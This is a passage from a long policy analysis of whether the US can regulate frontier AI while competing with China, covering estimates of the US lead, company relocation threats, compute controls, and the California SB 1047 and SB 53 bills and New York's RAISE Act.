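The two explanations also differ in how much they depend on rivalry between states. Koonin's beneficiaries would want better medicine even without that rivalry. But if Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, is right that governments protect powerful companies because they add to national power, then capture is partly a product of rivalry, and a government with less to fear abroad would have less reason to protect those companies.

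### Pretext or real fear

The main objection to the commercial view is that AI companies do not always behave as it predicts. The heads of the leading companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026, and Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation. Defenders of the view can answer that a large company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to comply with. That is possible, but if both support for regulation and opposition to it count as proof of self-interest, no company behaviour could count against the view.

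Some officials also plainly fear China. Transformer, which is critical of the race story, cites Axios reporters who spoke privately with senior members of the Biden administration and found that every conversation came back to keeping China from winning. Officials have little reason to keep up a pretext in private. The government has also acted on this fear at the expense of American companies, which it would hardly have done if the industry fully controlled it. Abiri reports that new limits on chip exports in 2025 cost Nvidia about $8 billion of sales in a single quarter.

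A company that fears Chinese AI should want strict protection against the theft of its own models, even if the precautions slow its research, so its willingness to accept them is a good test of its sincerity. It should also distinguish between kinds of rules. A lobbyist who cites competition with China to oppose a mere disclosure requirement is probably using it as a pretext, but the same argument against a long pause could be sincere.

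Congress could test more directly whether objections based on China are sincere by offering a pacing limit that would lapse if the American lead fell below, say, six months. Anyone whose only objection was China should be willing to discuss the threshold and how to measure it, and those who still refused would have to give another reason.

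## The view that one country can regulate without losing the race

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much safety rules would reduce America's lead over China, and argues that they would barely reduce it. He accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, unlike those who call it a fiction, and he wants America to win it. If he is right about the rules, Congress could pass them while the rivalry was still at full strength.

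### Alexander's calculation

Alexander estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the burden of rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and report alarming results.

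Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models, and Alexander puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work because it pays higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 percent instead. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for the demands he expects next, outside audits and chips that report their location. Training then costs 2 percent more, and the tenfold advantage falls to 10 divided by 1.02, or about 9.8.

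The two 1 percent figures are the least certain part of this calculation, because one is the informal opinion of unnamed employees and the other is a guess about laws nobody had yet written. Alexander wonders whether he is off by a factor of ten, and whether ten such rules might accumulate. The starting advantage could also be smaller, since he expects it to fall to about two if America sells advanced chips to China. The table below repeats the calculation with these inputs. Its last column assumes that tenfold computing power is worth one to two years and that every doubling is worth the same amount.

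| Added cost of training | Advantage left, starting from 10 | Advantage left, starting from 2 | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 1.96 | 3 to 6 days |
| 20% | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1 to 2 months |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 4 to 7 months |

The conclusion holds even with a tenfold error, though the loss would then be one to two months, which is no longer trivial. It fails only if rules double the cost of training and America has also sold the chips. By the same conversion, the chip sales alone would set America back 8 to 17 months. Alexander therefore finds it odd that David Sacks, who cited the race as a reason to fight safety rules, also worked to loosen the export controls.

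If the training run were cheaper, the rules would add a larger percentage to its cost. If GPT-6 cost $2.5 billion to train, the tests would add 1 percent and the full burden of the rules would be 10 percent.

A more serious flaw in the calculation is that it converts delay into money. A month-long test delays a rich company as much as a poor one. If the test holds up only the public release, the company can train its next model in the meantime, so each release comes a month later than it would have. But if the test holds up internal use, and the company needs each model to help build the next, the delays accumulate. A company that builds two models a year would then lose two months of its lead every year, and an eight-month lead would last four years.

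Alexander's estimate also covers only rules for developers. He worries more about laws that burden the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, because he expects China to compete mainly by putting AI to use.

### How large the lead is

The tenfold figure has held up fairly well. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage in computing power at nine to one in October 2026. But a lead in computing power does not correspond closely to a lead in models. Estimates of the lead in models that year ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months.

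The best documented of these estimates is the Commerce Department's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard tests. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier. The best American model at the time, GPT-5.5, had roughly twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

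DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, compared with CAISI's eight. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On one public mathematics exam, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, and the strongest models all score near the top on easy ones. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, so eight months is the more credible figure for that model.

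Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, put the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. He does not explain how it was measured. His other evidence is mostly about popularity. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese. He also says the latest Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. That price difference is reason enough to use them even if they are well behind.

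Both estimates predate Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. Fedasiuk thought the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

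Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. For the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had it attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It was also given 41 flaws in browser software and never used one to run its own code, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. A government that mainly fears cyberattacks would therefore see a larger American lead than one that judges models by how well they satisfy programmers. The lead in hacking also varies between Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an American model from February.

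Other widely quoted figures, like those Abiri cited, are differences in test scores and cannot be converted into months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent by October.

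Even on a well-designed index, the same gap in points can represent different amounts of time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI's comparison for 2026 put the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. Yet at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured after September 2024, 8 points should take almost seven months. The most likely reason is that the frontier moved faster in 2026, so each point represented less time.

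The newest reports suggest the gap may widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These are forecasts, and Moonshot has an interest in how Washington and Beijing read them. For now, four to eight months seems a reasonable working range for the gap.

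### How long America could slow down alone

Alexander left a pause out of his calculation because most of its supporters want China to join. He thought rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially might come around the time China solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. Members of Congress drafted a pacing rule in 2026.

If China keeps up its present speed, an American pause uses up the lead month for month. If America instead slows to half speed, as in the earlier example, the lead lasts twice as long, but America needs two months to delay any given level of capability by one month. Either way, it loses one month of lead for each month of delay. The last column of the table assumes that the government wants to keep three months of lead in reserve, since it would be unlikely to plan to use up the whole lead.

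| Estimate of the lead | Pause until the lead is gone | Half speed until the lead is gone | Pause that keeps three months in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders-China: a couple of weeks | 2 weeks | 1 month | None |
| Graylin: 2 to 3 months | 2 to 3 months | 4 to 6 months | None |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models: 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023: 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 4 months |
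| CAISI: 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 5 months |
| Ahmed: up to 9 months | Up to 9 months | Up to 18 months | Up to 6 months |

In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up America's lead. Every row of the table allows less than a year. America could therefore take the extra time and keep its lead only if China also slowed down, whether or not it agreed to.

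One country might be able to regulate its AI companies without losing the race. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that a government considering a slowdown needs to know how far behind Chinese models would be while American companies were slowing, not how far behind they are today. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gains from America through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation. If Chinese developers could manage only half their present speed without American help, an eight-month lead would last through a 16-month pause. In *America First*, mtslive also thinks that pacing American companies would slow open models elsewhere, but concedes that the size of the American contribution is hard to estimate.

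Parrack prefers to measure the lead in computing power. Once AI systems do much of the research, more chips mean more researchers and more experiments at once, so a country with nine times the computing power could make up lost ground quickly. A rule that slowed training but let companies go on building data centres would preserve that advantage. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when America could not. If five American companies shared the advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Transformer found no concerted Chinese attempt at this, but the Chinese government might think it worth trying if it saw America slowing down.

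Some supporters of a pause agree that America could not pause alone for long without losing the race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead would allow. He would still pause research at once, to gain time and show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China remained determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan puts America's lead at stake in a negotiation, and rivalry between states still prevents a slowdown as long as he thinks is needed.

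### The case against giving up any time

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had answered the September appeals with a burst of posts about winning. People who take this position need to explain why a few days or weeks would matter. One reason would be that AI speeds up AI research. If research were running ten times faster at the decisive moment, Alexander's three to six days would be worth one to two months of progress at the old speed, and whoever was ahead might pull further away. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, says this acceleration has been under way since roughly the summer of 2026.

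But if a lead of days matters that much, America should worry even more about theft, since a spy who copies a finished model could erase the lead overnight. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their unreleased models, and that chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. He thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules would slow America or speed it up relative to China. His argument answers objections to disclosure and security rules quite well, but it doesn't answer objections to a pause.

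The value of a short lead is also disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination. Graylin points out that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive uses, and that officers reportedly planned recent operations in Iran with a model 20 months old. Such an approval delay is longer than CAISI's estimate of the lead, and the Pentagon could shorten it without anyone training models faster.

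### Good rules without a lasting lead

Graylin reaches Alexander's conclusion from nearly opposite premises. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (July 2026), he and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget official in American intelligence, argue against the beliefs that America can stay ahead by denying its technology to others and that rules at home would hold it back. They begin with the Commerce Department's 12 June order that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders.

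Graylin and Rosenwasser say that three years of limits on chips had failed to open a lasting gap. Over roughly that time, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter to about 61 percent of usage among the top models. They argue that domestic rules need not hold a country back, because China reviews every public AI service before launch and its industry has kept advancing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has also found that Chinese companies advanced under strict rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser acknowledge that heavy-handed regulation can make a young industry rigid, citing Europe.

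Graylin and Rosenwasser's case against export controls is weaker than their case for regulation. The gap between the two countries narrowed under the controls, but it might have narrowed faster without them, and Moonshot's fear of losing its overseas computing power suggests that tighter controls would hurt it. Alexander wants the controls strengthened because the American lead he relies on comes entirely from chips. He thinks America can adopt modest rules without losing the race because its lead is large. Graylin and Rosenwasser reach the same conclusion because they think no lead will last and success depends on how widely and safely an economy uses AI.

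Neither argument supports a long pause. Alexander's margin is too small to allow one, and the Chinese reviews that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite determine whether a company may offer a model to the public but do not limit how fast it may build the next one.

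## The view that national rules would fall short even in peacetime

China's reviews also cannot stop a developer in another country from building something more capable. Steven Koonin thinks every national rule has this weakness. In his June 2026 paper, he argues that AI development crosses borders too easily and leaves too few visible traces for any government to limit it alone. If he is right, even a government that wanted to regulate and had no rival to fear could not restrain AI development by itself.

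### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, and that many already do. He thinks the research and large training runs that produce more capable models are different, because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions work on them, researchers publish the methods, and anyone can rent computing power. A national law can bind the developers within its reach, but it cannot determine what capabilities exist in the world. He complains that treating "regulate AI" as a single project makes rules on development look as workable as rules on use.

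Koonin supports this by comparing how easily outsiders can detect dangerous work. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and reactors that satellites can photograph, and its tests cause tremors. A biological weapons programme is easier to hide, but it may first have to order suspicious DNA sequences, run large trials or vaccinate its own population. Training an AI model leaves no such sign. Koonin gives the example of training a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on a rented cluster of computers. He writes that nobody outside could distinguish this work from weather forecasting.

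This argument is strongest for inspectors examining another country. A government can demand records from companies on its own soil, question their staff and prosecute anyone who lies. Koonin himself relies on such powers. He would make frontier developers keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, which could order fixes before a problem became a crisis. That is stricter than a disclosure duty but weaker than licensing, which he rejects because requiring approval implies an ability to stop something.

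Another part of Koonin's case depends on rivalry between states, so it would lose force in peacetime. He says that states break burdensome agreements, especially when keeping them would give an adversary the advantage, and he wants America to stay at the frontier partly for that reason. But he also worries that companies might leave and that foreign models might replace whatever a national rule held back, and those concerns would remain.

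### Whether companies would leave

Banks accept close supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin argues that AI companies have no comparable dependence, and that one that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". Companies have made such threats several times, and what they did afterwards is a rough test of his claim.

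In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this "blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that two days after the threat, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Decoder (2023) thought OpenAI had never intended to give up more than 500 million customers to Google. Altman had also said he'd heard that the draft would be "pulled back", so he may have been bargaining over the text rather than planning to leave.

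Meta went further in July 2024, when it announced it would keep its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text, out of the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that European companies would be unable to use the model even though Meta was releasing it under an open licence. The dispute was over data protection law, not the AI Act, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*. Meta stayed in the European market, however, and in March 2025 it launched its AI assistant there in six languages, as Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request* reported. The European version handled only text, and the licence for Llama 4 again excluded the EU, according to TestingCatalog's *Meta limits AI features in EU*.

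An older dispute also ended in a compromise. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how Google threatened in 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law that would make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site before the two sides reached an agreement.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 gave similar warnings in 2024. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether companies would have left.

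Wiener's reply exposes a gap in Koonin's comparison with banks. A rule based on where a model is trained stops applying if the company trains it in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). A rule on sales, by contrast, applies wherever the company trains its models. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the EU's law may cover even a model that a company never releases to the public.

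How much a government can demand in exchange for access depends on the size of its market. In an invented example, a company earns a yearly profit of 40 in America, 20 in the EU and 3 in Britain. It would accept a test that costs 5 a year to stay in America or the EU, but not to stay in Britain alone. If the EU already requires the test, Britain can require the same one at almost no extra cost to the company. If the EU alone imposed a pacing rule that cost 30 a year, the company would leave, but it would accept that rule to stay in America.

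America is also the country that the companies would find physically hardest to leave. Anthropic's enormous commitments for computing and infrastructure would be hard to move, and a new host country would need data centres and electricity on the same scale. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told an interviewer in September 2026 that Britain lacked both in the quantities needed to build superintelligence. To stop a company from leaving, a government could block the export of its chips, much as America already restricts chip sales to China. Researchers could move more easily than data centres, though they would need visas and many would have to uproot their families. Relocation is therefore a serious threat to a small country with strict rules, but a much weaker one to the United States.

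### Substitutes for what a rule holds back

Customers and criminals can switch to a foreign model even if no AI company moves abroad. In November 2026 the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned about this in *Guardrails for growth*. It said Chinese developers were producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Such models could become widespread in the British economy even though British law could not reach their makers. A foreign alternative became available to Americans in June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic withdrew its two best models.

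The effect of a rule then depends on how soon a substitute arrives. Suppose a law delays an American model by *d* months, and a foreign model of equal ability appears *L* months after the American one would have. Anyone able to use the foreign model waits for whichever is shorter, *d* or *L*. If the lag is eight months, a two-month test delays the capability by two months, but a two-year halt delays it by only eight. For the remaining sixteen months, the halt affects only whose model people use. The lag would grow if the halt also slowed foreign developers.

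A government can forbid its businesses to use an unapproved foreign model, and most would obey. Even a private company can keep law-abiding Europeans from using model parameters that people elsewhere may download, as Meta's licence shows. Neither a law nor a licence would deter someone planning a cyberattack. The availability of foreign substitutes therefore weakens rules against misuse more than rules against accidents inside a leading company. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its newest system, slowing that developer helps until another one reaches the same point.

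### Friendly competitors and Britain's missing bill

If political rivalry subsided, states would still compete for investment, jobs and tax revenue, as allies routinely do. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta offered Britain the multimodal Llama model it withheld from the EU, although the two had similar data protection laws. Governments do not always compete by offering the weakest rules. According to Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Austria has hoped to attract leading AI companies to the EU by offering stable law, after Washington's sudden interventions disrupted Anthropic. Governments can also agree on minimum standards, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show with the plan for a global minimum corporate tax rate.

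Britain has put off its own AI law for more than two years. In July 2024, a new Labour government promised in the King's Speech, which opens Parliament, to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful" models (Euronews, 2024). No bill followed, and the May 2026 speech did not include one, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026).

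The pressure grew that autumn under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. At the Labour Party conference in late September, Narayan told Politico that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, said Narayan was overstating the law, under which a developer who copies material without a licence risks a lawsuit, not a ban. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), which the minister delivered in London on 12 October, gave a better reason, that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

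On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wanted the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He announced no frontier AI bill. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to examine advanced models before release, as happens with aircraft and medicines. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring this the next day.

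Reynolds told the BBC that taking a legal step and losing access to the frontier models as a result would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He added that no one country could pass a law for this. His argument has little to do with rivalry with China, because Britain depends mainly on models from an ally and would still do so if Washington and Beijing made peace.

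But Reynolds did not distinguish between pacing rules and testing requirements. A British pacing rule would indeed do little to slow companies in California, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A testing requirement modelled on the EU's would be less demanding for them, and the European cases suggest that companies would be more likely to delay or reduce their products than to withdraw completely. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also found delay. The British government has not entirely followed Reynolds's reasoning either. In October it proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

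### What a government can find and slow

Koonin's rented cluster is a poor guide to the largest training runs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 2,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 32,000 such chips in that time. A customer might rent 2,000 chips without attracting attention, but 32,000, with the electricity and cooling they need, are much harder to hide from a government that can question power companies and chip suppliers.

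*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case that governments can detect large concentrations of chips, count chips and deny them to particular users, partly because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. A government could therefore create the dependence that Koonin finds missing by requiring companies to accept supervision in order to get chips or use a large data centre, just as a bank must accept supervision to get a charter.

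Hardware controls become less effective as AI methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a task that once took 32,000 chips would take only 2,000 after four years, and progress may well be faster. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it once covered. Hardware controls are therefore better suited to slowing the development of new capabilities than to keeping old ones scarce.

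A rule that binds only the few leading companies would be enough for many purposes, even if it fails Koonin's test of whether rules can determine what capabilities exist anywhere. It can still delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability. If the leaders slowed down for six months and the followers were eight months behind, the world would gain the full six months. Governments could use that time to repair software and protect hospitals and power grids, the kind of defensive work Koonin recommends. The gain would run out as the followers caught up, unless their governments adopted similar rules. Friendly relations would make that easier to arrange, but each government would still be tempted to let its own companies take the lead.

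The four views disagree about what has blocked strict rules and whether an easing of rivalry between states would remove the obstacle. People also disagree about whether American law permits the government to license or pause AI development, and whether regulators know enough to apply such rules. Past attempts to halt profitable technologies help show whether governments restrain their industries when they face no pressing foreign rival, and whether the restraint lasts when other countries continue.

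## What was blocked and what passed in California and New York

California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier AI developers and signed a milder one a year later. New York's governor signed a bill only on condition that the legislature soften it. Neither governor is responsible for defence or foreign policy, so fear of China should have mattered less to them than to officials in Washington. The stricter rules failed anyway, so some other obstacle probably contributed.

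### Two California bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

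The strictest part of SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained, or from using it for anything except training and testing. This was not licensing, because the company would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval. The state's Attorney General could have sued if the company broke the law. Because the ban covered internal use, it could also have stopped a company from using a dangerous model to build the next one, which is what worries Amodei most.

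The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

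| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Check cloud customers who could train such a model | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
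| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires slightly more than disclosure, because a company that promises in its plan to withhold a dangerous model must keep that promise or risk a penalty. But the company decides what to promise, and it may weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

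SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, and $300 million for a later one. The bill would also have let the state claim damages. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is unlikely to deter a company of Anthropic's size from hurrying a release, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to that much roughly every eight minutes.

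### Newsom's reasons for the veto

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill might curtail innovation. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could adapt as the technology changed. He did not give China as a reason for the veto, and he agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

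Two of these objections apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold as the earlier bill, applies most of its duties to even fewer companies, and its requirements depend no more on where a model is used. Newsom could reasonably reply that a poorly targeted law does less damage if it is easy to obey, but that would mean the burden on developers mattered more to him than the earlier bill's coverage.

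### What the opponents argued

In his letter for OpenAI, Jason Kwon argued mainly that California's bill would hurt innovation and that the rules should be federal. He warned that engineers might leave the state and said a clear federal framework would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China", according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. Kwon thus cited China to argue that the federal government should regulate instead of California. That gave little reason to oppose strict rules themselves, because a federal law with the same contents would have bound the same companies.

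Eight California members of Congress also urged Newsom to veto the bill. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had already written to Wiener on 7 August 2024 and pointed out that the House Science Committee had jurisdiction over AI (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, cited Lofgren and another of the eight, Ro Khanna, when it wrote to Newsom. Their objections were useful to the industry because they were Democrats, like Newsom.

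Meta and venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz were especially worried about the bill's effect on open-weight models. The bill partly addressed this concern by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. It still required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm.

The drafting had at least one real flaw. The definition of a modified copy included models fine-tuned (trained further) with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out cheaper fine-tuning, which is an obvious way to remove a model's safeguards. The legislature could have fixed this without giving up audits or the ban on dangerous releases.

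### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened researchers and policy experts to recommend what California should do instead, as Lawfare recounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they completed in June, took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. A government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits, so it can begin by making companies disclose what they know and use that evidence to write better rules later.

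In July Wiener expanded SB 53 to include these ideas. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the change as applying the experts' recommendations. The bill became somewhat weaker over the next two months. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the July version would have made companies publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, which no major developer was then doing. Under the final law, only the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of these assessments, in confidence. Wiener told colleagues that the Attorney General would also lose the power to issue regulations under the law, according to a transcript on CalMatters. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

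One change to the bill is hard to reconcile with fear of China. In July, according to Carnegie, the bill required a report if an outsider gained unauthorised access to a model's parameters. The signed law requires one only if the access results in death or injury. If a foreign spy copied an American model and nobody was hurt, the developer would therefore have no duty to tell the state. The law does make large developers describe how they protect unreleased models, but those descriptions would not reveal whether the protections had failed.

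Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Meta called it a step towards the kind of regulation it supported, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. OpenAI still had concerns. The reception was probably warmer because the costly duties had been removed. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law required little new of them. It also held competitors to a similar standard, which benefits a company that was already careful.

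Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In the headline of *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office credited the bill with helping the companies it regulated. But Newsom said it "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

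### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, only after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York closely into line with California. It removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also gave its Department of Financial Services a role in overseeing developers.

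Illinois has since enacted SB 315, the bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported in May 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Similar bills have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is forming around published safety plans. That consensus does not cover stopping a model that fails a safety test.

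### Attempts to override the states

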